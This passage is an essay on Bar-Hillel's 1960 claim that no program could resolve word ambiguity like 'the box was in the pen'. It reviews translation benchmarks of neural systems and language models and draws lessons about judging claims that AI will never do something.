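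A network trained only on translations sees much less text, and less varied text, than one trained on general writing. In *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues added knowledge from models trained on general text to neural translation systems, and found that the systems then handled common sense better.

### Early tests of neural systems

Jie He and colleagues named their test after Bar-Hillel's sentence. Linguists and translators wrote 600 pairs of Chinese sentences, each built around one ambiguity that common sense resolves. The ambiguity was in a word in 200 pairs and in the grammar in the rest. For example, one Chinese word means "attack" in a sentence about an army and an enemy's building, but "research" in a sentence about solving a technical problem over two years. For each sentence, the researchers gave a translation system a correct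 English translation and one with the wrong meaning, and recorded which it scored as more probable.

A Transformer trained on nine million translated sentences preferred the correct translation 60.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On ambiguous words, it did so 56.5 per cent of the time. In 74 per cent of the word pairs, it got one sentence right and the other wrong, which means that it chose the same meaning regardless of context. In the other 26 per cent, it got both right or both wrong. Combined with the 56.5 per cent accuracy, this implies that it got both sentences right in only about one pair in five.

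Language models of the time did better on a related task, in which the researchers removed the Chinese and asked which English sentence was more plausible. BERT, a model that Google had trained on general text, chose correctly in 82 per cent of the word cases. The scores are not directly comparable, but they fit the idea that general text supplied knowledge that the translations lacked. The Transformer's accuracy was also still rising when the researchers ran out of training data.

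A later test had systems produce their own translations. *DIBIMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) used 667 English sentences with ambiguous words, such as "He poured a shot of whiskey". It listed good and bad translations of each word in eight languages. For "shot" in this sentence, the German word "Gläschen" (a small glass) is good and "Injektion" (an injection) is bad. The newest systems tested date from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 chose a good translation 71 per cent of the time, DeepL 66 per cent and Google Translate 57 per cent. These percentages leave out translations that matched neither list, which were a quarter of GPT-4's.

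When the systems chose a wrong meaning, it was more common than the right one in over three quarters of cases. Given "An example is the best agency of instruction", DeepL wrote the Italian "agenzia", the word for a travel or news agency. Averaged over all the systems, accuracy was about 35 points lower for a word's rarest meanings than for its most common one. Bar-Hillel feared such errors from choosing by frequency, although these networks could also use context and often did.

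### Why the famous sentence is a poor test

A correct translation of "The box was in the pen" is very little evidence that a modern language model can choose the right meaning of an ambiguous word. Textbooks and papers have printed the sentence with its explanation for more than sixty years, and a large language model's training data is bound to include many of them. A model could have memorized the right answer and still mistranslate a similar sentence about a different object.

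New minimal pairs are a better test because a model can't have memorised a sentence somebody has just written, and it can't get both halves right by always choosing the same meaning. The writer also has to avoid words that give the answer away by association, as "ink" does in "The ink was in the pen". The sentences about the trophy and the suitcase contain no such clue.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) used pairs of examples in which always choosing the same pronoun scores 50 per cent. In one pair, somebody has not been to the river for a while and is glad to see "it" again. The French for "it" has to be "la" if "river" is translated as the feminine "rivière", and "le" if it is translated as the masculine "fleuve". OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the right French sentence 97 per cent of the time when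 told to reason step by step, compared with 64 per cent for NLLB-200, an older neural translation system. This is much better than the systems that Davis tried in 2016. But the task requires grammar more than knowledge of the world, and the test had been public since 2018, so some of it may have been in the training data.

Researchers have also run language models on the Chinese test, but their scores do not show how many ambiguities a model resolved. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, beat GPT-4o on ambiguous words and that ordinary models did better on ambiguous grammar. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found no clear difference between four models. Both papers used automatic scores that reward similarity to a reference translation, and *New Trends* points out that a correct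 translation loses marks if it uses different words.

Another way to rule out memory is to give a word a meaning it has never had. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested language models by putting a false definition of a familiar word in the prompt and asking them to translate a sentence containing it. The models used the new meaning in 75 per cent of their answers and the familiar one in 19 per cent, and the larger models used the new meaning nearly every time. Common words were harder to redefine than rare ones, so frequency still had some influence. The experiment shows that a model can use a meaning given in the prompt instead of the one it has learned, which a program that chooses by frequency cannot do. It does not test whether the model can supply a missing fact, such as the size of a box.

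### The best systems in 2025 and 2026

The main comparison of translation systems is the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) described translation from English into Spanish as "close to flawless". In the subtitle of the next year's report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues urged the field to give up easy tests. The report covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, with human evaluation for half the pairs.

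Google's Gemini 2.5 won most often in the human evaluation, according to *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a summary by one of the report's co-authors. The large language models, which are trained on general text, scored higher on every task than the dedicated neural translation systems, represented by Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex.

These rankings mostly compare machines with each other. On ordinary text in widely used languages, the best machines now do so well that it is hard to tell them apart with standard tests, and some researchers claim that they translate as well as a layperson. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects texts that people translate correctly but machines get wrong. Contributors submitted 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each with a correct translation and rules for spotting the expected mistake.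 They could submit an example only if at most two of the ten or so systems on the platform passed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 29 systems, passed about 40 per cent of a difficult selection from these examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed about a third and Google Translate about 2 per cent. The human translations passed about 99 per cent under most of the automatic checkers, but the translators had also written the rules. Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, and its scores do not measure how often a machine gets an ordinary sentence wrong.

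Choosing between the meanings of a word is still one of the most common difficulties in the collection, along with metaphor and cultural knowledge. Most systems translated the "paper" that a researcher submits to a workshop as "Papier", the German word for the material, where a German academic would write "Artikel" or "Paper". Another sentence, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", resembles Bar-Hillel's example. The nurses must be men because they hold a men's record, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word "sestry", which means female nurses.

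The systems could usually produce the right word once a likely mistake had been pointed out, but they were poor at spotting such mistakes themselves. When the researchers included the contributors' rules in the prompt, the average pass rate of the models they tried rose from 7 to 90 per cent. A large rise was to be expected, because some rules nearly state the answer. But when the models had to write their own rules before translating, the rate reached only 13 per cent.

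Human readers often missed the mistakes too. Twenty-two people fluent in both languages rated a sample of the translations out of 100. At first they gave the human versions an average of 81 and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best machine translator, 77. After they had read the rules, the human versions rose to 91 and Gemini's fell to 68. Bar-Hillel saw this danger in 1960, that readers would miss mistakes in smooth output.

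## What the case shows about claims that AI can never do something

Most of Bar-Hillel's 1960 argument has held up. It failed where he moved from the fact that none of his colleagues had a serious proposal for making a machine reason from knowledge of the world to a claim about every imaginable program.

### Which steps stood and which failed

Bar-Hillel started from the claim that choosing the right meaning of "pen" takes knowledge of how big things are, and that claim is now widely accepted. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, reported that everyone working on machine translation had come to accept the need for such knowledge. He added that knowing the sizes is not enough, because the reader also has to reason that a thing inside another thing is normally smaller. Later experiments fit this view. Neural systems trained only on translations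 often ignored the context when choosing between meanings, and they did better once researchers added knowledge from general text.

Bar-Hillel was also right that more surrounding text does not supply the missing fact. A story about Little John could run to a thousand pages without mentioning the size of a playpen. In 1962 he gave up his hope that authors leave enough formal clues in their texts for a machine to translate without understanding. But he was looking for those clues in the text to be translated. Most of the useful ones, including plenty of evidence about the sizes of playpens, were in millions of other documents, and language models learn from such documents.

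Bar-Hillel was partly right about the universal encyclopedia. He called it chimerical, and as a plan for people to carry out by hand, it more or less was. The best-known attempt was Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which the mathematician Jonathan Tennenbaum describes in a 2020 series on AI for Asia Times. Lenat's group gave its program more than 2 million facts and 24 million rules and assertions, and had to write many of them one by one. Cyc did not lead to the translation systems that now work. Bar-Hillel wrongly assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge. According to an article from the University of Edinburgh, the computer scientist Richard Sutton has since argued that methods based on heavy computation beat those based on human knowledge "by a large margin".

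Bar-Hillel's point about the infinity of facts is weaker than it looks. One rule for comparing numbers yields all his facts about the eight chairs. A pocket calculator gives sums that nobody has stored in it, so an infinite number of facts does not in itself defeat a finite machine. The harder problem was how a machine would find the relevant fact. Bar-Hillel had raised this with McCarthy in 1958 but left it out of the appendix.

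Bar-Hillel had good reason to say that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw inferences as people do. But he went too far with the word "imaginable", which also covers programs that nobody had thought of yet. Claude Shannon had already published one ingredient of the later solution, probabilistic models of language, in 1948, twelve years before the appendix. Researchers lacked the means to make such a model good. The IBM 701 used in the Georgetown demonstration could do about 2,000 multiplications a second. Training a large language model in the mid-2020s took roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would have taken that computer more than a hundred trillion years.

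The remaining conclusion is that a service of human quality must employ a post-editor. Macklovitch calls the argument "logically impeccable" on a narrow reading, because a process that needs a person for even one sentence is not fully automatic. This is true, but whether the conclusion holds then depends on the standard the machine has to meet. If it has to avoid every mistake that a reader would find absurd, the conclusion still holds in 2026, as the example of the two nurses with the men's record shows. If it has to match the average translator, which was Bar-Hillel's stated standard, a rare absurd mistake is not enough to decide whether the conclusion holds.

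### The case against learning

Bar-Hillel's 1962 lecture matters more for the verdict than the appendix does, because the systems that eventually succeeded were learning machines. Much of what he said about the machines of his day was accurate, and nobody could reasonably have inferred from Samuel's checkers program that a machine could learn to translate.

Bar-Hillel's dismissal of machine induction was harsh but defensible as a report on the research of 1962. But when he called machines that perform induction "pipe dreams", he made the same jump as two years earlier, from the fact that nobody had done something to the claim that nobody would. Language models perform induction in a practical sense, though philosophers still disagree about what justifies it.

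His argument that children can learn language from so little only because of a special brain structure has held up better. If a child hears 300,000 utterances of five words each, in line with his estimate, that is 1.5 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words, about seven million times as many. His estimate was probably too low, but even if a child hears 35 million words by the age of five, Llama 3 was trained on about 300,000 times as many.

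Bar-Hillel's advice to wait for a computer with an infant's starting state assumed that a machine would have to learn language the way a child does. Language models start from random settings and make up for it by training on more text than any child could read. They show that a machine did not have to learn from as little experience as a child has, but they do not refute the claim that a general-purpose learner would fail with only that much.

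### What his defenders got right

Macklovitch gave his verdict of "(almost entirely) Right" at a symposium in Israel in 1995, and he had good evidence for it. He knew of no estimate that gave machine translation more than 5 per cent of the world market, and he thought even that figure generous. Machines competed with people in translating two kinds of text: text on a very narrow subject, such as the Canadian weather forecasts translated by a system called METEO, and text whose readers would accept lower quality. He thought Bar-Hillel, who died in 1975, would not have changed his mind substantially if he had seen the next twenty years of AI.

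Macklovitch also followed Bar-Hillel's practical advice. His group in Quebec was building TransCheck, a program that compared a finished translation with the original and pointed out likely errors, such as words that look alike in the two languages but differ in meaning. The group planned to have it check numbers too, a job that bores human revisers and that a computer can do reliably. A program that finds only some errors still improves the final text, while a partly correct machine translation can take up more of a translator's time than it saves.

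Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, credited Bar-Hillel with the field's first "sober assessments" and with correctly forecasting the obstacles it would face. Nirenburg agreed that a complete database of world knowledge was unattainable, but thought an incomplete one could still be useful. This answers the encyclopedia objection better than Bar-Hillel allowed for, since human translators do not know everything either.

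Both defenders also made forecasts. Macklovitch wrote that fully automatic systems would "never contribute more than marginally" to meeting the demand for translation, then added "or at least not for many, many years to come". Nirenburg was more careful. He pointed out that the best chess programs knew little about strategy and still beat the programs that AI researchers had filled with chess knowledge, and he asked how much harder translation was than chess. He expected statistical methods to run into the open-endedness of language and a shortage of translated text. He thought fashion might then swing back towards explicit models of the mind, as it seemed to do every thirty years, but thirty years later the field relies more heavily than ever on learning from text.

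The case looks confusing because people run together three claims that Bar-Hillel made:

- That no method available in 1960 could choose the right meaning of "pen" except by a trick made for that sentence. This was true.
- That fully automatic translation of human quality would not arrive in the foreseeable future. This was a sound forecast. It held for more than fifty years, and commercial systems still failed at simple pronouns in 2016.
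- That no imaginable program would ever make the choice. This was false.

Because the forecast held for so long, the claim that AI could never do the task looked stronger than it was. By 1995 researchers had 35 years of failure, which was good evidence about the methods tried so far. But they could not tell from it whether the task was impossible or would take sixty years, because the record up to then would have been the same in either case.

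### Mistakes that read well

Bar-Hillel's warning about fluent mistranslations has held up better than anything else in his 1960 survey. He feared that one might lead a reader "to actions which he would not have taken" with a correct translation. He borrowed the Harvard group's rule that whenever a machine prints a single, grammatical translation, that translation should be "failsafe", or at least as safe as an average translator's. If the machine couldn't meet that standard, he wanted its output to show how uncertain the translation was.

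Developers did the opposite, building statistical and neural systems that normally produce one fluent translation whether or not the choice was close. The bilingual readers at first missed mistakes of this kind, then marked Gemini 3.1 Pro down once they knew what to look for. But contributors had chosen those texts to be hard for machines, so the test does not show how often readers miss errors in ordinary work.

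Better systems can even make mistakes harder for a human checker to catch. A checker who finds a serious mistake on every page keeps reading carefully, but after two hundred good pages in a row, they probably read less carefully and miss the mistake on the next one. Bar-Hillel had the same worry about specialist glossaries.

### Two opposite morals

People have used the case to warn against both optimism and pessimism. Michael Farrell, a translator, introduces Bar-Hillel as one of the first people to say that machines would never translate like humans. In Farrell's telling, that claim was premature.

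Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion. It cites Bar-Hillel to warn entrepreneurs who think they are close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The column relies on what Bar-Hillel called the fallacy of the first step. Getting a machine to do something badly for the first time is usually much easier than then getting it to do that thing well, and the fallacy is to assume that the second step is only a matter of time.

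A chess story in the same column shows both the strength and the weakness of this idea. In October 1967 Bar-Hillel was about to tell a conference that a computer might make six or seven good opening moves and still be unable to play the rest of a game. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had told the audience that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt already played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly conceded that he seemed to have been wrong. He later played the program himself at MIT. It made textbook moves, each within a second or so, until he deliberately chose an inferior tenth move. The program then calculated for about a minute and a half and made a terrible blunder.

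He had been right about that program, and right to test it with a position that was not in the books, but thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. The fallacy of the first step is to assume that early success shows full success will follow. Pointing out that fallacy does not show that full success won't follow, so a prediction of failure needs a further argument.

In Asia Times (2020), Tennenbaum also used Bar-Hillel's appendix as a warning against hype, but he conceded more. He wrote that the prediction had seemed to be confirmed for thirty years, and he called the results of later learning systems almost miraculous. He denied only that these systems understand what they translate.

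Chen (2023), in *Trust, understanding, and machine translation*, defends Bar-Hillel with the same denial. Chen holds that translators have a responsibility to understand both languages, that machines trained on text alone do not, and that people therefore have to stay involved. He improves on Bar-Hillel's example with a pen refill, which is a container that belongs inside a pen. A rule that containers do not fit inside writing pens would settle the original sentence but fail for the refill. This is a strong objection to rules written by people, but a weaker one to a system that has learned from text about refills as well as boxes. A further requirement of understanding may be a good reason to keep a person in charge, but it cannot support Bar-Hillel's original claim, because he defined high quality by comparing a machine's output with a translator's.

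### Later claims of the same form

In 1984 Terry Winograd, whose early work on language had impressed AI researchers, wrote in *Scientific American* that the limits of formalising meaning in context made it impossible "at present - and conceivably forever" to write programs that come close to full mimicry of human understanding of language. Macklovitch quotes the passage with approval. "Conceivably" makes this much weaker than "no imaginable program", and people can still argue about what full mimicry would require. But Winograd's reason has the same gap as Bar-Hillel's, because it holds only if somebody has to formalise the meaning before a program can use it. Language models now translate, summarise and answer questions, his three example tasks, without anyone having formalised the meaning.

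The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus discussed Bar-Hillel's example and came to think that context matters even more than facts, since a character in a James Bond film who whispers that the box is in the pen may well mean a writing pen. He later held that people are always already in some context, so the ambiguity never arises for them. In his first attack on the field, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus had concluded that significant progress in two of four areas of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain.

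Dreyfus's claim is conditional, so it is harder to assess. Neural networks borrow loosely from the brain, which supports him, but they run on digital computers, which counts against him. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger, in *Machine Translation: Early Criticisms Revisited* (2024), conclude that the performance of language models in translation casts doubt on his criticism, at least if one judges by behaviour alone. They suggest that training on vast amounts of text gives the models a rough substitute for the grasp of a whole situation that he thought machines lacked.

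Some of these claims meet contrary evidence very quickly. In *Using NLU in Context for Question Answering*, Ball (2017) called the inadequacies of statistical approaches "unresolvable" for truly effective understanding of language. Ball was promoting his own company's system, which relied on human-defined patterns of meaning. Yet his comparison of results included a neural network that had answered 36 per cent of path-finding questions correctly and a newer one that had answered 97.7 per cent correctly. Google's researchers introduced the Transformer in the same year.

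Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, was more careful when he criticised Google Translate in *The Atlantic* in 2018. He showed that it mangled simple passages and said it understood nothing, but he saw no reason in principle why machines could not one day translate admirably. He thought they would first need ideas, emotions and experiences like a person's, and that this was extremely far away. In 2023 he told an interviewer that the progress of AI, which had come sooner than he expected, had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

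The most modest claim has lasted best. In a 1992 textbook, which Macklovitch also quotes, John Hutchins and Harold Somers wrote that it was "at present impossible in practice" to code all the knowledge that a translation system might need, and that this was unlikely to change in the near future. They limited the claim to their own time and to knowledge that people code, so nothing that has happened since contradicts it.

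### Proofs of impossibility

Some claims that computers can never do something are certainly true. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. This result is now known as the halting problem, and its proof takes a few lines.

1. Suppose that such a program exists, and call it H.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs for ever. If H answers no, D stops.
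3. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D runs for ever. If H answers that D will run for ever, D stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

This argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it covers programs that nobody has thought of yet, and faster computers or more data would not change it. It is narrower than it sounds, because a program can still give the right answer in a great many cases.

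Bar-Hillel knew this kind of proof well. In the first of his 1962 lectures, he reported that he and his colleagues had proved that no procedure can decide, for every grammar of a certain common type, whether a simpler type of grammar could describe the same language. They showed that such a procedure would also solve a problem that the logician Emil Post had already proved unsolvable. He had no proof for his verdict on learning machines later in the series, only the failures so far and the lack of a promising idea.

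People cannot solve the halting problem in general either, as far as anyone knows, but they choose the right meaning of "pen" without effort. A physical system, the human brain, can therefore do the task. This does not show that a computer can do it, or that anyone will find out how, but a person who says "never" about an ordinary human ability has to explain what the brain has that no machine could have. Bar-Hillel could only point to an innate faculty of language that nobody understood.

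### How far the lesson goes

The optimists' predictions failed before Bar-Hillel's did. Erwin Reifler, who led the machine translation group at the University of Washington, wrote that it would "not be very long" before researchers solved the remaining linguistic problems for a number of important languages. In August 1957 he also predicted that within about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance, eliminating all human work on the input side. By the spring of 1959, Bar-Hillel noted, the best estimates still put a reliable print reader five years away. Also in 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. A sponsor deciding in 1960 what to fund over the next decade would have done much better to listen to Bar-Hillel than to Reifler.

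Stories like this one also give a misleading idea of how often "never" turns out to be wrong. Suppose experts made a hundred such claims in 1960 and twenty have since failed. If writers retell eighteen of the failures, because they make good stories, and only two of the eighty claims that still stand, the experts will be wrong in 90 per cent of the cases a reader sees, although they were wrong in only 20 per cent of all cases. Nobody has compiled the full list of real claims needed to calculate the actual rate.

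Even if we knew how often such claims fail, we could infer little about a particular task. Machines learned to translate "pen" correctly because people had written trillions of words containing indirect evidence about the sizes of things, and because computers became fast enough to learn from them. A task without such a record might require a different method, and the pen example gives no reason to expect that one will be found.

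The case is more useful as a source of questions to ask about new claims that AI will never do something. Each question comes from one step of Bar-Hillel's argument.

1. What exactly does the task require that present systems lack, and how could one test for it? Bar-Hillel did this well. He named the missing knowledge, and his pair of sentences about the inkstand still makes a good test.

2. Could the machine get what it lacks from somewhere else? He showed that the surrounding text would not supply the size of a playpen, but he did not consider what a machine might learn from everything else that people had written.

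3. Does the claim assume that people must write the knowledge down, or understand an ability before they can build it? The objection to the encyclopedia rested on this assumption, and so did Winograd's doubts in 1984.

4. Is there a proof that covers every possible program, or has nobody found a method yet? If it is the latter, the claim needs a date and a list of what would change it. Bar-Hillel stated such a condition in 1959 but not in 1960.

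5. What standard does the machine have to meet, do people meet it themselves, and how often do the hard cases come up? Bar-Hillel wavered on the standard and had no figures for the hard cases.
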